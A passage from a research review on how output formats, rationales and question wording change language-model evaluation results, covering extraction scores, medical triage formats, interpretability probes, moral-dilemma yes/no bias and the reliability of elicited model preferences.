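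The trained extractor has its own bias. When Molfese and colleagues gave it replies designed to choose no option, it often picked one anyway, usually the correct one, apparently by answering the question itself. Some of the 2.3 points could therefore come from the extractor's knowledge. It also rarely detected when the reasoning contradicted the chosen letter. One model wrote that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then answered "B. Africa".

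Much larger format effects occur in information extraction, where a model has to find items such as names and dates in a text. The usual score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where *P* is the share of extracted items that are correct and *R* is the share of correct items that the model found. Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Lost in Formatting*, ran more than 280 experiments with fine-tuned models. In some cases, changing only the output format shifted F1 by more than 40%, and no format was always best. *Format Matters*, which tested 13 open-weight models that had no such fine-tuning for the task, reports gaps of 2 to 46 points.

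Such totals don't show whether a model failed to find a name or wrote it in a form the program couldn't read. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, by Long, Nguyen and colleagues, separates the two by calculating one score for replies that follow the format and another for all replies. The first score excludes most parsing failures, but it can mislead if models follow the format more often on easy questions.

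### When a rationale changes the judgement

Writing first can also make a judgement worse. Asking for reasons changed the cover-letter ratings, but there was no correct rating to compare them with. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* tests the effect of writing a rationale by comparing the model's predictions with what real shoppers did. The prompts contain a shopper's history and details of an offer, so the model has the facts it needs and only has to predict whether the shopper will respond.

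The scored readout is the probability of an immediate YES, rescaled so that YES and NO add up to one:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{YES} \mid x)}{P(\text{YES} \mid x) + P(\text{NO} \mid x)}$$

The generated readout is the same quantity, measured after the model has written two to four sentences of reasoning. The case and the final request for YES or NO stay the same, so the added reasoning is the only difference.

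The researchers used Qwen3.5-27B and four versions of it with additional training. The table shows how much better the scored readout ranked shoppers, in AUC points (hundredths of the AUC):

| Additional training | Grocery coupons, South-East Asia | Online vouchers, South-East Asia | Grocery campaigns, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.2 | +2.5 | +3.9 |
| Many customer decisions, answer only | +1.5 | +8.4 | – |
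| Surveys answered in character | +9.5 | +14.5 | – |
| Customer decisions with rationales | +13.7 | +12.5 | +9.3 |
| The US task itself, answer only | – | – | +3.0 |

With two other comparisons included, the readout without a rationale ranked shoppers better in 12 of 13 cases. The researchers calculate that a result this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.003 if neither readout were better. That calculation treats the cases as independent, but 11 of them come from versions of one model tested on the same three tasks. Still, the direction is consistent, and there was a difference of 8.7 points in a separate test that changed only the order of the verdict and the reasoning.

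The researchers also conclude that the gap grows with training on the task, but the table only partly supports this. Training on surveys produced some of the largest gaps, while training on the US task produced a smaller gap than no training. Even the version trained to write rationales lost 9 to 14 points when it wrote one.

The model's rationales usually left out the most useful evidence. The best predictor of whether a shopper would use a grocery coupon was how often that shopper had done so before. Only 17% of the rationales mentioned this rate, and many used stock phrases about price instead. When the model wrote a rationale before answering, the rank correlation between the rate and its prediction fell from 0.72 to 0.31. In the US test, the best predictor was the campaign's track record, which the version trained on that task often cited. The correlation between that record and its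 predictions barely changed (0.74 to 0.72), and it lost only 3 points.

The rank correlation fell, so the rationale must have changed more than just the scale. Some of the change was random variation between rationales, since combining three of them recovered 28% of the gap. Thinking blocks that were empty or contained neutral text left the ranking almost unchanged, so the content of the rationale was responsible. The most likely explanation is that the model's final answer relied more on what the rationale mentioned and less on the rest of the prompt. This evidence is observational, because the researchers didn't edit the rationales to put the missing fact back.

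The researchers also compared both readouts with the likelihood that the model stated before giving any verdict. For this comparison, they used the grocery coupon test and the version of the model trained on many customer decisions. In that test, 19.9% of shoppers used the coupon.

| Readout | AUC | Brier score (lower is better) | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | 0.697 | 0.469 | 75.9% |
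| Generated | 0.682 | 0.219 | 21.3% |
| Stated likelihood | 0.689 | 0.149 | 22.2% |

The scored readout ranked shoppers slightly better than the other readouts did but greatly overestimated how many would use the coupon. Predicting 19.9% for everyone would have given a Brier score of 0.159, far better than the scored readout's 0.469. The stated likelihood ranked shoppers almost as well and had realistic values. But for the version trained on the US task, whose scored readout was already well calibrated, using the stated likelihood instead lowered the AUC by 4.6 points.

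### Models that reason before the visible reply

A reasoning model can think in free text before it begins the template. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the templates lowered Qwen3 32B's mathematics score by about 7 points with thinking off and by almost nothing with it on. Most of the other open-weight models also lost little on the reasoning tests once they could think first. In writing tasks, however, asking for LaTeX, a typesetting format, still lowered the quality of the prose even with thinking on.

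Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy on average even with thinking off, as long as software didn't enforce the template. Fan found a possible exception at the limit of a stronger model's ability. On AIME mathematics competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON. With extended thinking, the loss shrank from 5.3 points to 2.3. Neither loss was statistically significant. For 2026 models that reason first, a JSON template probably reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, on most reasoning tasks, provided the token limit is generous and the scorer can read the answer.

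An evaluator can no longer assume that an answer-only format shows what a model would say without reasoning. GPT-5.5, for example, may reason out of sight before it gives a bare number. Its interface also doesn't provide token probabilities, so the researchers in the shopper study couldn't get a scored readout from it. They could only compare likelihoods stated before a visible explanation with likelihoods stated after one. The likelihoods stated before the explanation ranked shoppers better by 1.4 AUC points.

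## Does the format change what the model represents, or only how it answers?

In the few models whose internals researchers have examined, the format seems mainly to change how the model answers. In the clearest case, a small model lost accuracy on medical questions because of the letters attached to the options. Much of the other evidence is weaker than it looks, because the design of language models guarantees part of the result. Some evidence also suggests that asking a question changes the internal state from which the model answers.

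Two formats can lead to different answers either because the model assesses the case differently (representation shift) or because it expresses the same assessment differently (output mapping). The answers alone can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers have to look at hidden states.

### What causal masking guarantees

At each layer, a language model updates the hidden state of a token using the states of other tokens, a step known as attention. In the models behind most chatbots, a token can use only itself and the tokens before it. Researchers call this restriction causal masking. If $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at position *t* after layer ℓ, then

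$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = F_\ell\left(h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell)}\right)$$

so nothing after position *t* can affect it at any layer.

A list of tiers placed after the message about the swollen calf therefore can't change the message's hidden states, so we learn nothing about the format's effect by finding them identical in both formats.

The format instruction could still shift the model's representations after the message, where the model has to combine the facts before it answers. It could also shift them within the message if the instruction comes first, because the model then processes every word of the message with the instruction already in context. Many applications put format instructions in a system prompt before the user's message, so results from prompts that end with the instruction may not apply to them.

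### Sixty medical cases, with letters and without

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues tested the two hypotheses on 60 triage cases from a benchmark on which ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, had recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. Three open models received each case as a message in a patient's words. The letter format added 50 to 60 tokens to the message, with a list of the four tiers of care and an instruction to answer with a letter. The free-text format used only the message, and two model judges assigned each reply to a tier.

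| Model | Letter | Free text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% | +16.7 pp |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% | −10.0 pp |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0% | 68.3% | −6.7 pp |

The Qwen difference could easily be chance (p = 0.45), while both Gemma differences were significant. With more clinical wording, the differences went in the same directions but were smaller, and none was significant. Many cases had two acceptable tiers, so a model that always recommended C (a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) would have scored 63%. Only the letter format supplies the list of tiers, so the comparison also changes both how the model answers and what information it is given.

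In 14 cases, Gemma 4B was right in free text but wrong when it had to choose a letter. In all 14, it chose B (see a doctor in the next few weeks) when the answer key specified faster care. To test whether the model favoured the letter B, the researchers reassigned the letters to the same four descriptions in all 23 other ways. The model kept the same description, rather than the same letter, 64% of the time. Its average accuracy rose to 69.8%, close to its free-text score.

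This is good evidence for output mapping in Gemma 4B. The case and the descriptions of care stayed the same, so the original letters must have caused most of the loss. In the other two models, reassigning the letters lowered accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. Their advantage in the letter format must come from something else, possibly the list itself.

### From an option to its letter

Research on multiple-choice questions suggests how a model could identify the right option and still give the wrong letter. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in the text to another. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues identified "correct letter heads" in the model Chinchilla, which carry information from the correct option's label to the end of the prompt and make that letter more probable. According to *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), they also found "content gatherers", which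 carry information from the end of the correct option's text that influences the letter heads.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes this as two stages, in which the model decides on an option and then binds it to a symbol. The second stage is output mapping in a narrow sense. It may also depend on familiar labels, since *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that the behaviour of correct-letter heads doesn't fully carry over to labels other than A, B, C and D. Gemma 4B's errors would fit a failure to bind the right letter, but the triage study didn't trace these heads.

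The first stage is harder to classify. A model that compares four descriptions of care may extract different facts from the message than one that is about to write a paragraph. Finding a letter-binding circuit therefore doesn't rule out an earlier change in what the model represents.

### Looking for urgency in the hidden states

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues looked for medical information in the hidden states with sparse autoencoders. A hidden state in Gemma 4B is a list of 2,560 numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates the list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

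$$h \approx b + \sum_f a_f\, d_f$$

Here *b* is a constant, *d<sub>f</sub>* is the direction of feature *f*, and *a<sub>f</sub>* is how active the feature is. Training rewards a close approximation in which nearly all the activations are zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the text that activates it most. For example, one feature in Gemma 4B responds to "blood" in "white blood cell count". The approximation has an error of about 14% for the Gemma models and 34% for Qwen, so the features can miss information that the model has.

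In each model, the researchers selected three features that respond to medical text but rarely to other text. In both formats, these features were most active within the patient's message in at least 98% of cases. In the letter format, they were inactive at the decision token, which is the last token of the prompt. The hidden state at this token produces the first token of the reply, which in this format is the answer.

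The researchers acknowledge that causal masking explains why the features behave alike over the message. In Gemma 12B, they found that the hidden states at the end of the message differed between formats by a median of 0.28%, which is rounding error.

A medical feature also doesn't show how urgent a case is. The researchers therefore trained probes to tell the 28 cases in which emergency care was an acceptable answer from the other 32. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

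| Model | Message, letter | Message, free text | Decision token, letter | Decision token, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The drop from the message to the decision token is significant in Gemma 12B and Qwen but not in Gemma 4B. It is similar in size in both formats, so it can't by itself explain why the answers differ. In free text, the model also doesn't have to determine the urgency at that token, because it can still attend to the message as it writes.

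Such a probe can miss information that the model uses. In Qwen, the probe performed at chance at the decision token, yet the letters the model chose clearly depended on urgency. Qwen chose home monitoring in five of the eight cases where only home monitoring was acceptable, and an acceptable tier in 21 of the 28 cases that allowed emergency care. The model computes the letter from the hidden state at the decision token, so information about urgency must reach that state by the last layer. The probe used autoencoder features from layer 31 of 36, so either the information arrived later or the autoencoder lost it.

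The researchers also calculated how directly each feature at the decision token pushes the model towards a letter. With *u<sub>L</sub>* as the row of the output matrix *U* for letter *L*, the contribution of a feature is

$$c_{f,L} = a_f\,(d_f \cdot u_L)$$

In both Gemma models, features that were most active on the instructions and the list of tiers accounted for over 91% of the total absolute contribution. The medical features were inactive, so they contributed nothing. The calculation leaves out the remaining layers, which could still bring in information from the message.

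A natural-language autoencoder, which turns a hidden state into a description in words, gave a similar result. In all 60 cases, its description of Gemma 12B's decision token was mainly about the quiz format and secondarily about the patient's problem. The researchers didn't obtain corresponding descriptions for the free-text decision token, so this doesn't establish a difference between formats. Both results are compatible with output mapping, but also with the model having assessed the case differently just before the decision token.

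### Why the evidence remains correlational

A probe can succeed, or a feature can be active, without the model using the information, so researchers also have to change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes.

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues tested two interventions on Gemma 4B in the letter format. They removed the three features most closely aligned with the difference between the formats and, separately, pushed the hidden states toward free text. Neither intervention changed more than 2 of the 60 answers, and both changes were from C to B in cases where either answer was acceptable.

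This failure is weak evidence about where the effect arises, because the changes were small. Removing the features altered the hidden state by about 0.4% of its size on average, and the strongest push altered it by about 7%. The researchers found strong correlates of the format effect near the answer but couldn't use them to control it.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with Qwen 2.5 7B in *Interpretability without actionability*. Their probes separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982, but the model missed 79 of 144 hazards. Steering the model with 3,695 hazard-related features from a sparse autoencoder corrected none of these errors. The best method corrected 19 of the 79 but turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses.

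They report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model encodes and what it does. That figure matches the AUC minus the share of hazards the model caught (45%). But an AUC measures how well a score ranks cases, while the share of hazards caught also depends on how readily the model raises an alarm. The size of the gap therefore has no simple interpretation, though the model may still fail to act on information it encodes.

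The triage study included prompts with the instruction first, where masking no longer stops the instruction from affecting how the model represents the message. But the researchers used these prompts for a different purpose. They trained probes on Gemma 4B's last hidden state to predict which cases would switch between right and wrong when the format changed. When the format changed from a letter to free text, the AUC was 0.77 to 0.78, and putting the instruction first raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. When the format changed to the more clinical wording, putting the instruction first lowered the AUC by 0.08 to 0.13.

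The instruction's position therefore affects the information in the last hidden state. But this test didn't compare how the model represented the message in each format when the instruction came first, which is the case where a representation shift would be easiest to find.

### The same emergency in prose and as a letter

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the 60 cases to six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose hidden states are not available. They varied the wording of the case and the answer format separately:

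| Wording | Letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original clinical wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's own words | 84.4% | 78.7% |

The format had little effect when the prompt used clinical wording and a larger effect when it used the patient's own words. The prompts weren't perfectly matched, because the original letter version also asked for an explanation and a confidence score, while the patient version allowed only a letter.

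The difference was much larger in the four cases that clearly called for emergency care. When the prompt used the patient's own words, the models recommended too little urgency in 50.0% of free-text replies and 20.8% of letter answers. Every free-text error was a C instead of a D, the emergency department. In one of these cases, which described symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood), all 12 letter answers were D, but the judges scored only 3 or 6 of the 12 free-text replies as D, depending on the judge.

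The paragraphs named the condition, told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, and recommended being seen the same day, or going to an emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The models had evidently recognised the emergency in prose too, so output mapping and scoring are the more likely explanations. None of the four tiers exactly matches advice to be seen that day, or immediately if the test is bad.

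A physician reviewed 15 contested replies and, for every one, agreed with at least one judge about what it literally recommended, so the judges hadn't simply misread the advice. But the physician's own choice of tier matched the answer key for only six. Some of the apparent errors were therefore disagreements about the right standard of care.

In an earlier set of cases, the effect went the other way. An asthma case that called for emergency care produced these results in 25 attempts per format:

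| Model | Letter D | Free text scored as D |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 25 |

If the letter format generally made a model represent cases as less urgent, it should make the recommendations less urgent in both sets. It lowered urgency for asthma but raised it for ketoacidosis. That pattern fits output mapping better, because a recommendation near the boundary between two tiers can fall on either side. It doesn't rule out a change in representation that varies by case, and the researchers dropped a stronger claim when they revised their paper's title. The first title blamed the evaluation format and "not model capability", while the revised one says "not only model capability".

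### One change to three kinds of answer

An experiment on continents comes closer to a causal test. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave three small models the names of two countries, such as Kenya and China, and asked for the continent of one of them. The models had to answer with a noun ("Africa"), an adjective ("African") or an invented code ("dax"). For codes, the prompt included their meanings ("dax" for Africa, "wug" for Asia) but not which continent Kenya was in.

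Using only questions with noun answers, the researchers averaged the hidden states for each continent at the end of the prompt. The difference between two averages gave a direction, for example from Africa to Asia:

$$\Delta h = \kappa_{\text{Asia}} - \kappa_{\text{Africa}}$$

where κ is a continent's average position in a two-dimensional space fitted to these states. They then added this change while the model was answering about Kenya in another format. If adjectives rely on the same representation as nouns, "African" should lose ground to "Asian".

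It did so in all three models, and more than after any of eight random changes of the same size. With codes, Wei and colleagues counted only the mappings that a model could use correctly without interference. The change carried over in one of five such mappings in Qwen, none of four in Llama and none of two in Gemma. They conclude that nouns and adjectives share a component that codes mostly don't share.

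The adjective result favours output mapping, because changing what looks like the same content alters the answer in both formats. This evidence is weakened by how late the researchers made the change: after layer 34 of 36 in Qwen, layer 33 of 34 in Gemma and the last of 28 layers in Llama. In Llama, little more than the output matrix *U* remained. The change could have worked simply because "Africa" and "African" have similar rows in that matrix, without any common store of knowledge.

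The late timing also makes the failure with codes less informative. By then, a model may already have converted Africa into "dax", so changing the continent would no longer affect the answer. The model could have used the same knowledge at an earlier layer to choose the code.

Another result from the same experiment avoids part of this problem. The researchers deleted the continent information at each layer, using a separate fit for each format. In Qwen, the deletion reliably harmed answers from layer 27 onwards for nouns, adjectives and codes. In Llama, the harm began at layer 13 or 14 in all three formats.

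Causal masking doesn't guarantee this similarity, because the measured position comes after the format instruction. The models seem to depend on the continent at about the same depth in every answer format, which also supports output mapping. However, separate fits can't show that the representation itself is the same, and each of the two validation sets had only six questions per format.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

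A model can also encode information that it fails to express. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Probes on seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters identified the larger number 94% to 99% of the time. The models' own answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time, and two models almost always named the second number. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no errors.

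Training on the task raised the average accuracy of the answers from 57% to 92%, and adding the probe's training objective raised it to 95%. The models could learn to state the comparison, which suggests that much of the original problem lay in output mapping. But the probes had learned from many labelled comparisons, while the models, before this training, had seen only one example in the prompt. Yuchi and colleagues didn't intervene on the hidden states while a model was answering, so they can't tell whether the model used the information the probes read.

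The gap can be just as striking for facts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks correct answers above wrong ones:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}$$

A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states gives a higher *K* than any score based on its token probabilities. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who published or manufactured something. On average, a probe's *K* was 40% higher than that of the best of three token-probability scores. The advantage ranged from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma.

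One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The pool contained two correct and four wrong answers, so there were eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer to rank. Ranking the answers by the probability of writing them got three pairs right. Asking whether each answer was true got five right, and the probe got all eight right.

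For 7.2% of the questions, a model never wrote a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. These models can apparently distinguish a correct answer from wrong ones even when they almost never produce it.

This evidence doesn't clearly favour output mapping. To score "Volvo Buses", the researchers put that answer in the prompt and then probed the resulting hidden state. The answer could have helped the model retrieve an association that was not active when it had only the question. Recognising an answer and producing one may therefore involve different retrieval, as the multiple-choice tests also suggested. To support output mapping, a probe would have to find the correct answer in the hidden state before that answer appeared in the prompt.

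### Can the question change the state it asks about?

Asking a model for a number may also change the internal state that the number is meant to report. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tested this in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Martorell and Bianchi trained probes for four traits of a model's replies (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) and tracked these traits through 100 conversations per model. The probes measure directions in the hidden states and are not evidence that a model feels anything.

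After each reply, the researchers asked the model to rate one of the traits from 0 to 9. They compared the probe score at the start of its answer with the score at the start of its next ordinary reply, when it was not asked for a rating. The two scores differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Asking the model to give the length of the previous reply as a number shifted the probe score by the same amount.

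The ratings were more closely related to the model's hidden state after the question than before it. Averaged over the models, a one-standard-deviation increase in the probe score before the question was associated with an increase of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, compared with 0.09 to 0.33 for the score after the question. Shifting the hidden states along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and trait, so the models seem to use these directions when producing a rating. However, the rating was most closely linked to its own trait's probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations.

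This is the best evidence here that the representation shifts, but it concerns the effect of asking a question rather than of requiring a particular answer format. The comparison changed the user's whole message, and every question asked for a number. An open question about the same trait might have shifted the state just as much. Martorell and Bianchi point out that the score after the question could also partly reflect the number the model was about to give.

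Causal masking prevents the question from altering the hidden states of the earlier reply, which remain available through attention. Any shift is therefore limited to the state at the point where the model answers. To give an accurate rating, the model would have to attend to the earlier states, and Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it does.

### A test that could separate the hypotheses

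The most direct test would be to copy hidden states between formats, a method called activation patching. *Represented but misread* (2026) used it to study a related problem, whether further training changes what a model represents or how it uses that representation. The researchers copied hidden states from one version of a model into another, separately for the text and for the question after it, to tell the two sources of change apart.

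For the triage cases, researchers could put instructions of equal length before the patient's message, one asking for a one-letter answer and the other for prose. Both instructions should list the four tiers, so that they differ only in the format they request. Researchers could then copy the hidden states at the message's tokens from the letter run into the prose run. If the prose answer then recommends the tier chosen in the letter run, the format changed how the model represents the case. If the recommendation stays the same and only copying later positions changes it, the difference arises after the message.

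Copying the decision token's state alone would be harder to interpret, because that state also encodes that the answer should be a letter. The result also depends on which layer is copied. *Beyond Language* (2026) copied the last token's hidden state from prose prompts into mathematical ones in two small models. On average, about 70% of the ten most probable next tokens stayed the same, with less overlap in later layers. This is consistent with the formats sharing content in the middle layers and being processed differently near the end. But after a change in an early layer, later layers can still use information from the rest of the prompt, so high overlap in early layers doesn't prove that the two states had the same content.

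## Do moral judgements and preferences survive a change of format?

On moral dilemmas, a model's ratings, free-text decisions and yes/no answers rank the cases in much the same order, as long as the evaluator asks the yes/no question in several balanced ways. A single yes/no answer is much less reliable because some models answer "no" to almost anything. A model's preferences about its own future, such as whether developers should delete its weights, depend far more on how the evaluator asks.

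These questions have no answer key, so an evaluator can't find out which format is right by counting correct answers and has to check whether the formats agree. The problem isn't new. Röttger and colleagues raised it for forced choices on political questions in 2024, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*

### What a yes/no answer mixes together

Suppose an overloaded lifeboat will sink unless someone goes overboard, and an evaluator asks a model, "Do you approve of putting one person overboard? Answer yes or no." A "yes" may reflect approval, or it may reflect a bias towards the word "yes" or towards whichever option comes first in the prompt. Evaluators usually check for this by also asking whether the model opposes the act. A model that answers "no" to both questions has contradicted itself, but the evaluator still can't tell whether it was biased towards the word "no" or towards the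 second option.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these influences with a crossed design. It used 20 dilemmas about subjects such as assisted dying and redistribution. In each, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other follows the rule. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered in 23 configurations, mostly differing in how much reasoning they could do, for a total of 1.35 million trials. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because two about a vet triggered refusals in some models.

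Let *p*<sub>+</sub> be the probability that a model endorses the rule-breaking course when it has to say "yes" to do so, and *p*<sub>−</sub> the probability when it has to say "no". Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where *z* estimates the model's stance and *b* is the pull of the answer "yes". A consistent model has *b* = 0. One that always says "no" has *p*<sub>+</sub> = 0 and *p*<sub>−</sub> = 1, so *b* is −1 and *z* is 0, which gives no information about its morals.

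Huang measured *b* once with "yes" printed before "no" and once with the order reversed. The average of the two values is the pull of the word, and half the difference is the pull of the position:

$$b_{\text{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(b_{\text{yes first}} + b_{\text{no first}}), \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(b_{\text{yes first}} - b_{\text{no first}})$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest contrast, −0.91 with "yes" first. A bias toward the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a bias toward the second option for −0.21. Averaged over both versions of the question, the model said "no" more than 95% of the time with "yes" first and about 75% of the time with "no" first. The exact size of the contrast is uncertain because only 43% of the planned sets of answers were complete and readable. With a reasoning budget, the contrast shrank by 0.70.

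### A pull that the usual check misses

To separate the word "yes" from the affirmative verdict it expresses, Huang had models answer with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and varied which letter meant yes, the order of the letters, and whether the question used "approve" or "oppose". A consistent model would answer exactly half of these questions affirmatively. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, meaning it answered about 71% of them affirmatively. It often affirmed that it both approved of and opposed the same act.

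Luna's ordinary yes/no contrast was −0.08, with a confidence interval that included zero, so Luna would have ranked among the most consistent models on the usual check. An opposite pull away from the word "yes" may have cancelled the affirmative pull, or the affirmative pull may arise only when the model has to translate its verdict into a label. The affirmative pull also appeared with numerals, symbols and other labels, and was between +0.16 and +0.42 in all 15 combinations of label pair and reasoning effort.

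Luna's affirmative pull depended on how the question was reversed. When Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the other course of action, instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose", the pull fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. A pull of −0.29 towards "no" also appeared in the ordinary yes/no format. The +0.42 therefore describes Luna's response to one kind of question, not a general tendency to agree.

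The result also depends on treating "approve" and "oppose" as exact opposites. A person can reasonably do neither, so answering "no" to both questions isn't always a contradiction. But neutrality alone can't explain Sonnet 4.5's answers, because GPT-5.4 mini was also close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, and without reasoning it showed almost no bias towards either word.

### Why close calls move most

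To describe how a stance and a framing combine, Huang first estimated the stance without any yes/no question. Each model rated the acceptability of both courses in 24 prompts that varied the scale, its direction and the wording. The stance θ is the average rating of the rule-breaking course minus that of the other, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Huang then fitted

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

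where *m* is the size of the framing effect in the same units as θ, and *s* determines how gradually the answers change as the stance changes.

Suppose a model slightly favours the rule-breaking course, with θ = 0.1, *m* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.2. In one form of the question, the bracket is (0.1 + 0.3)/0.2 = 2, and the model endorses the act with probability 88%. In the other form, the bracket is (0.1 − 0.3)/0.2 = −1, and the probability is 27%. The same stance produces a clear majority for the act in one form and against it in the other.

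If θ is 0.9 and nothing else changes, the probabilities are 99.8% and 95.3%. The framing is as strong as before, but the gap between them has fallen from 61 points to less than 5. An evaluator who tests a model only on easy dilemmas may therefore conclude that it is robust when it isn't. Of the 18 dilemmas, 17 were close calls for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, so its fitted *m* of −0.03 is fairly good evidence that the word had little effect. Only three of the dilemmas were close calls for Gemini 3 Flash, so its small average contrast is less informative.

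In a test on ten new dilemmas, the model fitted to Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted an average word pull of −0.44, and the observed average was −0.49. It was poor at predicting which dilemmas would show larger effects, with a correlation of 0.20.

The equation can't show where in the model the format effect arises. Because *m* is added to θ, a question that changes the stance itself (retrieval and weighing) gives the same result as one that changes only how readily the model answers "yes" (output mapping).

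### Do ratings and free text agree?

Huang also had models state in their own words the single course of action they would take. Two model judges, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, classified 23,035 replies from 21 configurations. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies. When they both did, they always agreed on which course the model had chosen, so misreading by the judges can't explain much of what follows.

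Huang correlated each configuration's free-text decisions with its numerical ratings across the dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87, and the lowest was 0.77. The median correlation between free text and the balanced yes/no stance *z* was also 0.87. This correlation was 0.70 even for Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, which had an extreme preference for "no". Its yes/no answers still contained information about the dilemmas, but an evaluator needed both versions of the question to extract it.

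The free-text prompt removed the answer labels but still required a decision, which may partly explain why models committed to one so often. A correlation between formats can also be high even if a model endorses rule-breaking more often in one than in the other, because it measures only whether endorsement rises and falls across the same cases.

### How much of a preference belongs to the model?

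*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) reached a much less encouraging conclusion about preferences. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter for a model's welfare, if it has any, including shutdown, deletion of the model's weights, repetitive work and the freedom to leave a distressing conversation.

Each model answered five times through each of five instruments, meaning prompts designed to elicit a preference:

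- choosing between two described outcomes
- deciding when to stop collecting points as an attached cost rises, with the cost described in numbers
- the same task with the cost described in words
- stating an exchange rate between two outcomes
- predicting its own choice between two outcomes

Hung analysed the scores with generalisability theory, a statistical method for finding out how far a measurement would hold under other conditions. It divides the variation in scores among the things that varied in the experiment. After Hung put the instruments on a common scale, a score for model *m*, instrument *i* and outcome *o* in repetition *r* had five parts:

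$$X_{mior} = O_o + (IO)_{io} + (MO)_{mo} + (MIO)_{mio} + \varepsilon_{mior}$$

| Part | What it represents | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *O* | An outcome scores high or low with all models and instruments | 0.188 | 17.9% |
| *IO* | An instrument favours certain outcomes, whatever the model | 0.312 | 29.7% |
| *MO* | A model favours certain outcomes, whatever the instrument | 0.028 | 2.7% |
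| *MIO* | A model favours certain outcomes only with a particular instrument | 0.196 | 18.6% |
| ε | Repeated answers to the same prompt differ | 0.328 | 31.1% |

Only *MO* and *MIO* distinguish one model's preferences from another's. Of their combined variance, the share that depends on the instrument is

$$\frac{0.196}{0.196 + 0.028} \approx 87.6\%$$

The remaining 12.4% would survive a change of instrument. The two parts together make up only 21.3% of the total variance, so the instrument does not determine 87.6% of every answer.

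The method gives a positive share even when the instruments have no effect, because small samples make some random variation look systematic. In simulated data with no instrument effect, the share averaged 27.8% and was below 36.5% in 95% of the simulations. The share in the real data is well above that range, and it stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that fit the verbal scale poorly.

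However, the result covers only five of the eight models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The analysis required a complete set of scores, which Claude, Llama and Hermes lacked. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the questions and gave an exchange rate of exactly zero on every item that Hung could score.

The same variances show how dependable a model's whole set of preferences would be with *n<sub>i</sub>* instruments and *n<sub>r</sub>* repetitions:

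$$G = \frac{0.028}{0.028 + \dfrac{0.196}{n_i} + \dfrac{0.328}{n_i n_r}}$$

With one instrument and one repetition, *G* is about 0.05, and with five of each it is 0.35. From there, doubling the repetitions raises it only to 0.38, while doubling the instruments raises it to 0.52. Hung calculates that reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments. This assumes that results would vary as much across new instruments as they do across these five.

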